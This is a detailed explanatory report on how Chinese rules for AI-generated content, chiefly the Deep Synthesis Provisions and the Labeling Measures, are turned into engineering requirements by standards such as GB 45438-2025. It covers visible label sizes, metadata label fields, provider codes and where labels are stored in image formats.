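# How Chinese technical standards turn generative AI rules into engineering requirements

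## China's rules on AI-generated content and the kinds of standard that apply them

China regulates generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video, through short administrative rules and a larger body of technical standards. The rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, which usually acts with several ministries. They impose general duties on providers, such as labeling synthetic content or taking "effective measures" to make output more accurate. The standards supply the sizes, file formats and test methods. A company needs both because the rules rarely specify what its engineers must build, and a standard gets its force from a law or rule.

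The rules rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. The CAC cites the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes as its authority to issue the rules.

### The first label duties

In November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules for online audio and video, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Deepfakes were a large part of the reason. An official of the CAC (2019) told reporters that the technology could amplify existing risks in a market that already had 759 million online video users. Under Article 11 of the CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2019), providers and users who made or spread "non-authentic" audio or video with deep learning or virtual reality had to label it prominently. Under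 Article 12, a service that found an unlabeled item had to stop transmitting it at once and could resume only after adding the label.

Those rules left out text and still images. On 31 December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from 1 March 2022. Article 2 counts "generative or synthetic" algorithms as recommendation technology, and Article 9 requires a provider that finds synthetic information without a prominent label to add one before the information is passed on. (The word "prominent" is in the Chinese text but missing from the English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), by DigiChina, a Stanford University translation project.) Article 24 introduced a filing duty for services able to shape public opinion or mobilize people, and the later rules on generative AI reuse it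 for registration.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions came next, and the later labelling rules all build on them. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued the Provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

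### What Articles 16 and 17 demand

Article 16 of the CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers to use technical measures to label all content that their services generate or edit. The label must not interfere with use of the content, and providers must keep logs.

Article 17 applies where the content might confuse or mislead the public. Here the provider must tell people that the content is synthetic, with a label that, in the English wording on CYRILLA, an online library of internet law, is placed "prominently in a reasonable place or area". The duty covers:

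- chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person
- synthetic and imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces, and manipulated postures
- immersive, realistic virtual scenes
- any other service that generates or significantly alters information

The last item is so broad that the list covers nearly all generative services. Providers it doesn't cover must still offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Article 18 prohibits anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either label.

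Article 23 defines six terms, including "training data", but not "prominent" or "reasonable". An engineer at a video-generation company therefore has to decide how tall the letters of a label must be, and whether a label on the opening frame of a ten-minute film is prominent enough or must stay on screen throughout. It is also unclear where the "reasonable area" of a podcast is. A company could argue that it had complied whether its label covered half the picture or was grey text two pixels high.

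Article 16 is even harder to implement because it does not specify whether the label should be an entry in the file's metadata, a signal embedded in the pixels, or something else. Two companies could each invent a mark that satisfies the article but that no one else's software can read. The label would then lose much of its usefulness once the file left the service that made it and was posted on a social network.

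The CAC's first draft, from January 2022, was a little more concrete. It appears in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). It placed the label on a text in a spot such as the note on its source, and the label on synthetic speech could be a spoken explanation. The draft also required hidden marks so that providers could recognize and trace their own content. The final version dropped the tracing requirement and replaced the separate positions with the single phrase about a reasonable place. Neither version specified the size or duration of labels, so those details had to come from elsewhere.

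### From the Interim Measures to the Labeling Measures

In July 2023 the CAC and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

The Interim Measures add no new labelling rules, because Article 12 refers providers back to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The Measures' main duties concern data and output. According to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), Article 4 prohibits content such as incitement to subversion, terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information", and requires providers to prevent discrimination. Article 7 requires lawful sources of training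 data and measures to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires employers of the people who annotate data by hand to write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion.

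No article specifies how much harmful material a data set may contain, or how often a model may produce a prohibited answer before its provider has broken the rule. Read literally, Article 4 allows none, and no developer can guarantee that a large language model will meet that limit.

The fifth set of rules, the Labeling Measures, developed the duties in Articles 16 and 17. Four agencies signed them on 7 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. In AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 4 turns the duty in Article 17 into "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear. Article 5 turns the duty in Article 16 into "implicit" labels, which are machine-readable information in the file's data. Article 6 gives social networks and other platforms their own checking duties. Some of the wording is still loose ("appropriate positions", "conspicuous").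 However, Article 11 also requires providers to follow mandatory national standards, and this time a standard was ready.

The standardization authorities published *Labeling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (GB 45438-2025) on 28 February 2025, a week before the agencies signed the Measures. The standard's introduction already cites the Measures by name, and both documents took effect on the same day. A Geopolitechs newsletter analysis, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, attributes the paired release to industry's frustration with ambiguous rules that gave no practical guidance.

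### Who writes the standards

The Standardization Administration of China, rather than the CAC, publishes national standards. It belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation, and both names appear on the cover of each national standard discussed here. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of National Standards* (2022) divide the work differently for mandatory and recommended standards. For a mandatory standard, the ministry in charge of the field proposes the project, organizes the drafting, collects comments and runs the technical review. The Standardization Administration approves the project, assigns the number, notifies foreign governments and publishes the text with the State Council's authorization. For a recommended standard, the Standardization Administration is responsible for the whole process and delegates the drafting and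 review to a technical committee.

In cybersecurity that committee is TC260, which writes most Chinese standards on generative AI safety. The labeling standard came from the CAC because it is mandatory, and the CAC acted under the name of its Communist Party counterpart, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. TC260 proposed and administers the main safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its preface lists 41 drafting organizations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the police ministry, so some of the companies that must show their models are safe helped write the standard.

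### How far each document binds

The prefix on a standard's number shows whether it is formally mandatory ("GB", short for *guobiao* or "national standard") or recommended ("GB/T"). The *Standardization Law* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2017) reserves mandatory standards for health, safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Article 25 forbids anyone to sell or provide a product or service that fails to meet a mandatory standard. Violators face civil liability, penalties under other statutes and an entry in their credit record.

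Chinese lawyers disagree about whether this makes a mandatory standard a kind of law. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, argue that it does not, because a standard contains technical requirements, not legal rights and duties, and its compulsion is an "external constraint" that comes from the law behind it. Geopolitechs puts the authority of such standards close to that of law, and adds that they can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the legal provisions. The two views are compatible. An engineer who ignores GB 45438 puts the company in breach, but the breach is of the Standardization Law and Article 11 of the Labeling Measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation evidently also recognizes that standards depend on law for their force, since Article 8 of its *Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards* (2020)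 requires every mandatory standard to have a designated supervising department with legal power to act against violations.

In *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, Xi and Liu (2026) found that China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and departmental rules cite few standards, mostly mandatory ones, and often in vague terms. Some provisions cite standards that do not exist, so those provisions have no practical effect. Article 11 of the Labeling Measures is also somewhat vague because it refers to "mandatory national standards" without a title or number. Xi and Liu prefer that rules cite a standard directly but without its date, so that a revised standard applies without an amendment to the rule.

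Recommended standards are officially voluntary, and the state only "encourages" their use, but they can gain force in at least two ways. First, Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires a company to disclose which standards it follows, and its services must then meet them. Article 36 makes the company liable in civil law if they do not. Second, regulators can rely on the standards in their own procedures. GB/T 45654 states in its introduction that it supports registration, testing and evaluation, so it is not entirely voluntary for a company that must register a chatbot before launching it. It is less clear how strictly officials hold companies to every clause. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

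A practice guide has no formal force. In the preface to a guide on database security, *Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide* (2025), TC260's secretariat describes the series as "standards-related technical documents" that publicize standards and offer guidance. The Standardization Law does not list practice guides as a type of standard. Guides can be issued faster than standards. A national standard normally needs at least sixty days of public comment, but TC260 allowed two weeks in July 2026 for three draft guides supporting a mandatory standard on data erasure, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Three Draft Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), a notice from a trade group for American technology firms in China. The committee also uses guides for matters that a standard leaves open. One guide, issued at the same time as the Labeling Measures, sets out how to compose the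 code that identifies a provider inside a hidden label. Another, described in Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), covers how to classify and respond to security incidents in generative AI services.

Industry associations write group standards, which bind their members by agreement and which anyone else may choose to use. *Brief Analysis of Problems in China's Publication of Association Standards and Recommendations* (Li, 2026) reports that China had more than 110,000 of them by September 2025. One example is the Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025). Group standards may set stricter requirements than a mandatory national standard, but not weaker ones. A requirement is not necessarily law just because it appears in a Chinese document with an official-looking number.

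### One word for safety and security

The same Chinese document can have different English titles because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The official English title of GB/T 45654 is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", while CSET's translation has "Basic Safety Requirements". The translators explain that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers consider safety issues, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Likewise, the "security assessment" in Article 17 of the Interim Measures is the same as a "safety assessment".

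### Which document specifies which duty

The table lists the main duties and the documents that turn them into technical requirements or guidance. "DSP" stands for the Deep Synthesis Provisions, "IM" for the Interim Measures and "LM" for the Labeling Measures.

| Duty | Legal source | Document with the detail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a label that people can see or hear | DSP Art. 17; LM Art. 4 | GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory |
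| Add a machine-readable label to the file | DSP Art. 16; LM Art. 5 | GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory |
| Identify the provider by code in that label | LM Art. 5 | TC260 practice guide on provider codes | Non-binding |
| Record a platform's details in the file | LM Art. 6 | GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory |
| Use lawful training data of good quality | IM Art. 7 | GB/T 45654-2025; GB/T 45652 on training data | Recommended |
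| Set rules for data annotation and check the work | IM Art. 8 | GB/T 45654-2025; GB/T 45674 on annotation | Recommended |
| Prevent prohibited and discriminatory output | IM Art. 4 | GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended |
| Respond to illegal content and other incidents | IM Art. 14 | TC260 practice guide on emergency response | Non-binding |
| Assess safety before registration | IM Art. 17 | GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but supports registration |

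## How the duty to label became rules for visible and audible labels

From January 2023, the Deep Synthesis Provisions required "prominent" labels but did not define prominence in measurable terms. That August, the standards committee TC260 issued the first numerical specification, which was not binding. A binding one did not take effect until September 2025, after a public consultation and trials on large platforms.

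### The first numbers, in 2023

TC260 released a draft practice guide on 8 August 2023 and closed comments three days later. According to the law firm Akin's note *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the draft required a notice such as "AI-Generated" in the corners of the screen. The notice had to cover at least 0.3% of the screen or have letters at least 20 pixels high. The committee adopted the guide on 25 August and kept both minimums, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023).

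The word "or" allowed very small labels. A 1920-by-1080 picture has about 2.07 million pixels, and 0.3% of that is roughly 6,200. Eight Chinese characters, each 20 pixels square, cover only 3,200 pixels, so a label with about half the required area could still pass on height. A height of 20 pixels is also a smaller share of a higher-resolution picture, falling from 1.9% of the height of a 1080-pixel-tall picture to 0.9% of a 2160-pixel-tall one.

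The guide also covered chat windows. A provider had to keep a line such as "Generated by AI" on the screen, below the output or the input box, or spread pale lettering across the background (90% transparent, in the guide's example). If a service switched from a human to an AI and the user might not notice, a text or voice prompt had to announce the change. The 2025 standard has no equivalent of this last rule.

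### The 2024 drafts

On 14 September 2024, the CAC released drafts of both the Labeling Measures and the mandatory standard, as the law firm CMS reported in *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* (2024). The comment period for the standard lasted sixty days, until 13 November, compared with three days for the 2023 guide.

European companies used the time to ask how they should label content that is partly AI-generated and partly original, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The final standard doesn't include an answer. It defines AI-generated content as information that someone "generated" or "synthesized" with AI and sets no minimum share, which leaves it unclear how to label, for example, a photo in which AI replaced only the sky.

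The rules for text labels changed little between the draft and the final standard. Conventus Law (2024), a legal publisher, described a draft in which the label could be words or a badge, had to refer to both AI and generation, and could appear at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. The final standard keeps these three positions but allows a badge with only the letters "AI".

CMS read the draft Measures as taking effect in 2024, but the final versions gave companies until 1 September 2025 to comply. The CAC said it allowed a transition period of about six months because the technical work was complex and because of what it had learned from pilots.

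### Whose standard it is

Published accounts disagree about who produced the final GB 45438-2025. The regulatory news service MLex reports in *China sets mandatory national standard for AI content labeling method* (2025) that TC260 issued it. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), credits both TC260 and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The digital policy database Digital Policy Alert, in *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method*, states that TC260 ran the consultation and adopted the standard on 14 March 2025.

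According to the foreword, as translated by Geopolitechs, the standard is "proposed and managed by" the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC's office under its Party name. The foreword does not mention TC260.

TC260 released its guide on provider codes on 14 March, two weeks after the standard was published, according to the CAC announcement carried by zgm.cn (2025). It is easy to mistake this date for the standard's, because the two titles are nearly the same and the CAC presented both documents together with the Measures. TC260 may still have done much of the technical work on the standard, but the foreword lists no drafting organizations or individuals, so it is not clear from the public text who wrote the clauses.

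### Drafters and testers

The preface to TC260's safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 41 drafting organizations, of which 23 are companies, eight are universities and ten are state bodies or research institutes. The companies include model developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as a chipmaker, several security firms, a phone maker and a property platform. The universities include Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. The state bodies and research institutes include the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center. No American or European company is on the list.

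When a developer helps draft a standard, its engineers see the tests early and can object to a threshold that they think no model will meet. Rivals outside the group have to wait for the public draft. The committee benefits too, since people who run large models know which requirements are feasible. The preface does not record who argued for what, so DeepSeek's name there is not evidence that DeepSeek shaped, or even liked, any particular clause.

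The police institute's part is also hard to measure. Its presence at least gave investigators a way to ask for records and controls that they could use later. The institute's deputy director, Jin Bo, later wrote an article supporting the Labeling Measures, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor among the main drafters of GB/T 45654, explained the labeling rules to the public. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* mentions both. So some of the same people and institutions help write Chinese AI standards and then defend the rules in public.

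A fairly small group of specialists probably writes most of the standards and guides. The state-run China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first among the drafters of both GB/T 45654 and TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the security of AI applications. The same three people, Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, head the list of individual drafters in both.

The best account of how the labeling standard was made comes from the regulator. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau that turns policy goals into technical rules, wrote an article that appears in English as Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu writes that lawyers, engineers and standards specialists worked on the text while "leading internet platforms" took part in pilot tests, but does not name the platforms or give the results. Yu also says the drafters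 looked for labels that small and medium-sized websites could afford, which is one reason the standard permits hidden watermarks without requiring them. The 2023 guide had required them for images, audio and video.

### One rule, one standard and a growing number of guides

Yu calls the resulting structure "1+1+N". The first "1" is the Labeling Measures, which assign duties to generation providers, dissemination platforms, app stores and users. The second is GB 45438, and "N" stands for the practice guides.

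For video, the Measures require a prominent notice on the opening picture, and the standard specifies the height of its letters and how many seconds it must stay on screen. The CAC and its partner ministries can therefore keep the Measures unchanged if screens or formats change. There is no limit on the number of guides, and Yu expects new ones for AI agents and digital humans (computer-generated presenters and characters), which do not fit neatly into the categories of text, images, audio and video.

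TC260 released six guides on 28 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*. Companies therefore had the final versions only four days before the Measures and the standard took effect. At least one of the guides, on text files, had been open for comment from 24 June to 6 July, so a company following the consultation could have worked from the draft.

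In August 2025 a federation of electronics and information companies added a group standard below this structure. The standard, T/CFEII 0024-2025, covers how well a company manages its labels and includes a sample scoring method in an appendix.

### Five percent of the shortest side

GB 45438 replaced the pair of alternatives in the 2023 guide with a single proportion. On an image, the letters of the label must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side is long. For a 1920 by 1080 image the shortest side is 1080 pixels:

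1080 × 0.05 = 54 pixels

That is 2.7 times the old minimum of 20 pixels. The standard's example image label, 人工智能生成合成 ("generated and synthesized by artificial intelligence"), has eight characters. If each is 54 pixels square, the label is 432 pixels wide and covers about 1.1% of the picture, well above 0.3%.

The minimum character height increases in proportion to the picture's shortest side, reaching 108 pixels at 3840 by 2160. A phone video of 1080 by 1920 has the same minimum height as a 1920 by 1080 picture because their shortest sides are equal, but the eight characters take up 40% of the width instead of 22.5%. A shorter label such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated") also passes and takes up much less room. For a picture that isn't rectangular, the engineer measures the shortest side of a rectangle that encloses it.

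The new rule is weaker than the old 20-pixel height test for pictures whose shortest side is under 400 pixels, because it only requires letters to be 5% as high as that side. A 200-pixel thumbnail, for example, needs letters only 10 pixels high.

The standard gives no figure for contrast or transparency. Its clauses on images and video apply "clear and distinguishable" only to the typeface, while those on text and chat windows also mention color. The Measures' requirement that the label be prominent therefore still matters. A provider that used 54-pixel letters in faint grey on a grey sky would probably meet the standard's height requirement but still break the Measures.

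### Rules for each kind of content

The table lists the standard's minimum requirements. "Words" means a notice that contains either "人工智能" or "AI", and either "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesized).

| Content | Form | Position | Minimum size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
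| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed for words; none for the rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture | Letters 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Continuous display |

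The Chinese text uses *ying* (应), the term for a requirement in Chinese standards, for these clauses and *ke* (可, "may") for options, such as a second label at the end of a video. Geopolitechs translates most of the required clauses with "should", which makes them look like advice. The standard also quotes the two elements in Chinese characters. Under a literal reading, a foreign company that marks an image "AI-generated" in English has included the first element but not the second.

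**Text.** The corner mark is a small raised "AI". Yu explains that a label disturbs a reader more than a viewer, because text carries less information than a picture, and names the "TM" sign and China's "CCC" product mark as models for the corner mark. The label has to appear in only one place, so a fifty-page report may carry it only at the end, where many readers will never see it.

**Audio.** A spoken label must contain both elements and run at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. This prevents providers from rushing the notice. At that speed, the six characters of 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence") take between 2.3 and 3 seconds.

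The alternative is a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard sets no pitch, volume or duration. In ordinary Morse timing, a long signal lasts three short beats and the whole pattern, including pauses, lasts eleven, or 1.1 seconds if each beat is a tenth of a second. Yu recommends the rhythm for clips that are too short for a spoken notice, and finds it more distinctive than speech. But it is much harder to understand, since a listener unfamiliar with the rule will notice some beeps at most.

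A label at the beginning plays before the generated sound, and one at the end plays after it. For voice assistants, customer-service lines and navigation, "beginning" and "end" refer to each round of the exchange. A smart speaker without a screen would therefore have to give a signal in every round, which helps explain the appeal of a one-second rhythm.

A label placed outside the generated sound is also easy to cut off. Around the National Day holiday of 2024, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. A user could remove an audible label from the start of such a clip by trimming the first few seconds before posting it.

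A video's label must appear on the opening picture and last at least two seconds at normal playback speed. Repeating it later is optional, so a ten-minute film can carry a label in the picture for only 0.3% of its length. The Chinese text of the Measures also requires a notice around the playback area. (Geopolitechs's English translation makes the two positions alternatives, with "or" where the original has "and".) That notice lasts longer, but it is part of the app or website, so someone who receives only the file won't see it.

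Labels for virtual scenes follow the rules for video, except for the two-second requirement. A provider may repeat the label while the user moves around in the scene, and the standard sets no interval for repeating it.

In chat windows, the notice has to stay visible the whole time. It has no minimum size and may appear beside each answer, at the edge of the window or in the window's background. The standard's examples include a line at the bottom of the screen.

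### When a visible or audible label is compulsory

Article 4 of the Labeling Measures requires explicit labels only for services whose content might mislead the public, which are listed in the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

The boundary between the duty to label content and the lighter duty to offer users a labeling function moved while the rules were in draft, or at least became less clear. For visual content, the 2024 draft Measures tied the label to services that generate or alter faces and bodies. Conventus Law concluded that pictures without faces, and voices that aren't human, probably fell under the lighter duty. The final Article 4 sorts content by medium and refers simply to images and videos. An appendix to GB 45438 lists text-to-image tools, music generators and text-to-video tools among the typical cases, in addition to the older ones.

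It is unclear whether an AI-generated mountain landscape needs a label. The appendix is informative, so it creates no duty, and its list covers only services that "may" mislead the public. But in its published answers to reporters, the CAC summarized the duty as labeling generated text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes, without that condition, so a cautious provider will label the landscape. The CAC also noted that any separate state rules for activities such as news publishing, film production and artistic work take precedence.

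Article 4 lets providers of text and audio choose between a label in the content and a prominent notice in the interface. A chatbot can rely on the line at the bottom of its window, and a podcast app on a notice beside the play button. But if a provider offers downloading, copying or exporting, the resulting file must itself contain an explicit label. A downloaded podcast, for example, needs the spoken words or the rhythm. It is less clear whether a paragraph copied from a chat window needs a label, because Article 4 refers to "files" and a few lines on a clipboard probably don't count as one.

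Under GB 45438, companies that serve the public by selling access through a programming interface count as generation providers, so they cannot leave labeling entirely to their customers.

### Output without a visible label

Designers, advertisers and filmmakers often need a clean picture, and a line of text in the corner would make the output useless to them. The CAC said that it wrote Article 9 in response to such practical needs. The article was already in the 2024 draft, and it works as follows:

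1. A user asks for content without an explicit label.
2. The provider makes the user's labeling duty and responsibility for the content clear in the user agreement.
3. The provider may then hand over the content. Article 9 does not oblige it to do so, and does not mention whether it may charge.
4. The provider keeps logs, including information on who received the content, for at least six months.
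5. Before publishing the content, the user must declare that it is synthetic and label it, under Article 10.

Article 9 makes an exception only for the explicit label, not for the implicit label in the file's metadata, so a platform can still recognize the file if the metadata survives.

This exception shifts the duty from a company that the CAC can inspect to a user it may not know of. Article 9 does not require the provider to ask what the content is for or to check later whether the user labeled it. An honest agency will label its advertisement when it appears, but someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph of a disaster can accept the same agreement and will probably ignore it. The logs may then help the police find that person, but the provider can delete them after six months, even if the content first appears online a year after its creation.

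## Hidden labels in file metadata

A designer who gets an image without a visible label under Article 9 still receives a file with an implicit label in its metadata. Article 5 of the Labeling Measures requires generation providers to add this label whether or not the content might mislead anyone, so even the AI-generated mountain landscape needs one.

Metadata is descriptive data that a program stores in a file alongside the content. A phone photo's metadata usually includes the time and camera model, and often the location, but a viewer shows only the picture unless the user opens an information panel. The labels are hidden in the same way. GB 45438 defines an implicit label as one that users do not easily notice, and it doesn't require encryption, so anyone with a free metadata reader can normally see the label.

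### The seven fields

Clause 6.1 of the standard lists five pieces of information that an implicit label must contain. Appendix E arranges them, together with two spare fields, in a single line of JSON, a common notation that writes data as pairs of names and values. The metadata field that holds this line must have "AIGC" (for "AI-generated content") in its name. Appendix E is binding, while the examples in Appendix F are only illustrative.

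| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | "1" if the content is AI-generated, "2" if it may be, "3" if someone suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this piece of content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data with which the provider protects the content and the label |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the dissemination platform |
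| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this piece of content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data with which the platform protects the content and the label |

The three values of the Label field indicate how certain it is that AI generated the content, not how much of it AI generated. A photo in which AI replaced only the sky gets the same "1" as a picture made entirely from a prompt, provided the photo counts as AI-generated at all. The field has no value for "not AI-generated", so nobody can use it to certify a genuine photograph.

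A generation provider knows that its own output is AI-generated, so it has no reason to write anything but "1". Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a manual for customers of its labeling service, reserves "2" and "3" for dissemination platforms. Appendix E doesn't contain that restriction or explain how "may be" differs from "suspected". The difference comes from Article 6 of the Labeling Measures, which has platforms treat unlabeled content as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it AI-generated, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI.

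**ContentProducer and ProduceID.** The provider can use the number in ProduceID to find the account that requested the picture, if it kept the record. The number is meaningless without the provider's database, and the required fields do not include the user's name or account. This protects users from strangers who inspect the file, but it also means that an investigator needs the provider's help. GB 45438 lets the provider choose the number's length and format and sets no period for keeping the record.

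The two fields cause a problem when a platform labels a file that arrived without a label. The platform often can't know which service generated the content, yet clause 6.1 requires the provider and its number, and Appendix E has no value for "unknown".

When a provider first writes the label, no platform has handled the file yet, so the provider repeats its own name or code in `ContentPropagator` and its own content number in `PropagateID`. A platform replaces both values later.

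Under the standard, values should also consist "mainly" of 92 letters, digits and punctuation marks from the basic single-byte set, plus an escaped quotation mark. This list excludes Chinese characters and the space, so a company that writes its Chinese name in ContentProducer has to rely on the word "mainly" to comply. A code made of digits and Latin letters fits the restriction.

Summaries of the standard sometimes add requirements that its text doesn't contain. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identity standards for AI agents, lists a "generation timestamp" among the metadata fields and describes the standard as specifying watermark formats. Appendix E has no timestamp field, though providers may include a date in their content numbers. Clause 6.2 only permits watermarks. Digital signatures are also optional, and the standard doesn't require companies to build an interface for regulators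 to query their labels.

### A code for each provider

TC260's practice guide on provider codes offers a fixed alternative to using company names to identify who made a file. Names are unreliable because a chatbot, the company that runs it and the corporate group may all have different names, and any of these can change. The committee took comments on the draft from 23 January to 5 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*.

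The code builds on the unified social credit code, an 18-character registration number that Chinese companies already have. Alibaba Cloud's manual gives the meaning of each position. The sample below is for an invented company, G.

| Position | Sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 00 | Version of the coding rules |
| 3 | 1 | An organization ("2" for an individual) |
| 4 | 1 | The next 18 characters are a unified social credit code |
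| 5–22 | 91110000MA00GGG001 | The company's credit code |
| 23 | 1 | A generation service ("2" for a dissemination service) |
| 24–27 | 0001 | The company's number for the service or model |

The last five characters are an extension, which one of the manual's examples leaves out. The extension lets a company that runs both an image generator and a social network use the same credit code for both and still distinguish them. Four digits are enough for 10,000 services or models.

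Because the credit code is already public, anyone who reads the label can look up the company in the business register, and TC260 didn't need to set up its own registry. The standard also accepts a company's name, so a foreign company without a Chinese credit code can use that instead.

### One image on two platforms

Suppose that a user of G's service generates a picture of a burning factory. G gives it the number G-7351 and writes this label into the file (the line breaks are only for reading):

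```
{"AIGC":{
"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"001191110000MA00GGG00110001",
"ProduceID":"G-7351",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"001191110000MA00GGG00110001",
"PropagateID":"G-7351",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The user posts the picture on platform A. The platform reads the label, finds the "1", and replaces the values of ContentPropagator and PropagateID with its own code and number. A second person downloads the picture from A and posts it on platform B, which replaces both values with its own. Article 6 also gives platforms other duties, such as showing users a notice.

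| Field | File from G | File from A | File from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | G's code | G's code | G's code |
| ProduceID | G-7351 | G-7351 | G-7351 |
| ContentPropagator | G's code | A's code | B's code |
| PropagateID | G-7351 | A-5021 | B-2209 |

Clause 6.1 allows only one implicit label in each file's metadata, and the label's string has room for only one platform, so B cannot keep A's entry alongside its own.

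Now suppose the picture causes a panic on B, and an investigator has only the file from there. G can use G-7351 to identify the account that generated the picture, and B can use B-2209 to identify the account that posted it. But the file no longer refers to A, even if somebody first presented the picture as news there. A search of A's own records for G-7351 might find the post, but the investigator would first have to guess that the picture had been on A. The standard doesn't require B to save the values it overwrites.

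If copies of the picture turn up on five platforms with their labels intact, the shared ProduceID still links them to the same piece of generated content, even if the platforms have resized or compressed them differently.

In the article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the CAC wrote that the label keeps only the last platform because recording every platform would raise the cost of transmitting, storing and processing files. Yu said a full record would make tracing more effective, but gave no figures for the added cost. The extra storage looks small. With a 27-character code and a 22-character content number, each extra platform would add about 90 bytes, so ten would add less than a kilobyte to a picture that may take up a megabyte or more. Processing is the more plausible obstacle, since platforms would have to extend a list of varying length and decide what to do with entries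 they can't check. Yu also described the system as providing "end-to-end traceability". The label identifies the two ends of the chain, the generator and the latest platform, but omits the platforms in between.

### Where the string goes in a file

GB 45438 specifies the text of the label but not where in the file to put it. A JPEG image consists of segments, a PNG of chunks and an MP4 video of nested boxes, and most of these formats have several places for metadata. Two companies could therefore write identical labels in different places and fail to find each other's.

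TC260 dealt with this in its six practice guides of August 2025. Four cover text, image, audio and video files, one covers metadata security, and one describes a framework for detecting AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

The image guide relies mainly on XMP, the Extensible Metadata Platform, an international standard for metadata that many file formats can hold. TC260 created its own XMP namespace, a prefix that prevents its field names from clashing with anyone else's. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* lists the position in each format:

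| Format | Position of the label |
|---|---|
| JPEG | XMP data in the APP1 segment, a part of the file set aside for metadata |
| PNG | XMP data in an iTXt chunk, which holds international text |
| TIFF | A tag in the first image directory (IFD0) |
| GIF | XMP data in an application extension block |
| WebP, HEIF/HEIC | The corresponding metadata fields of each format |

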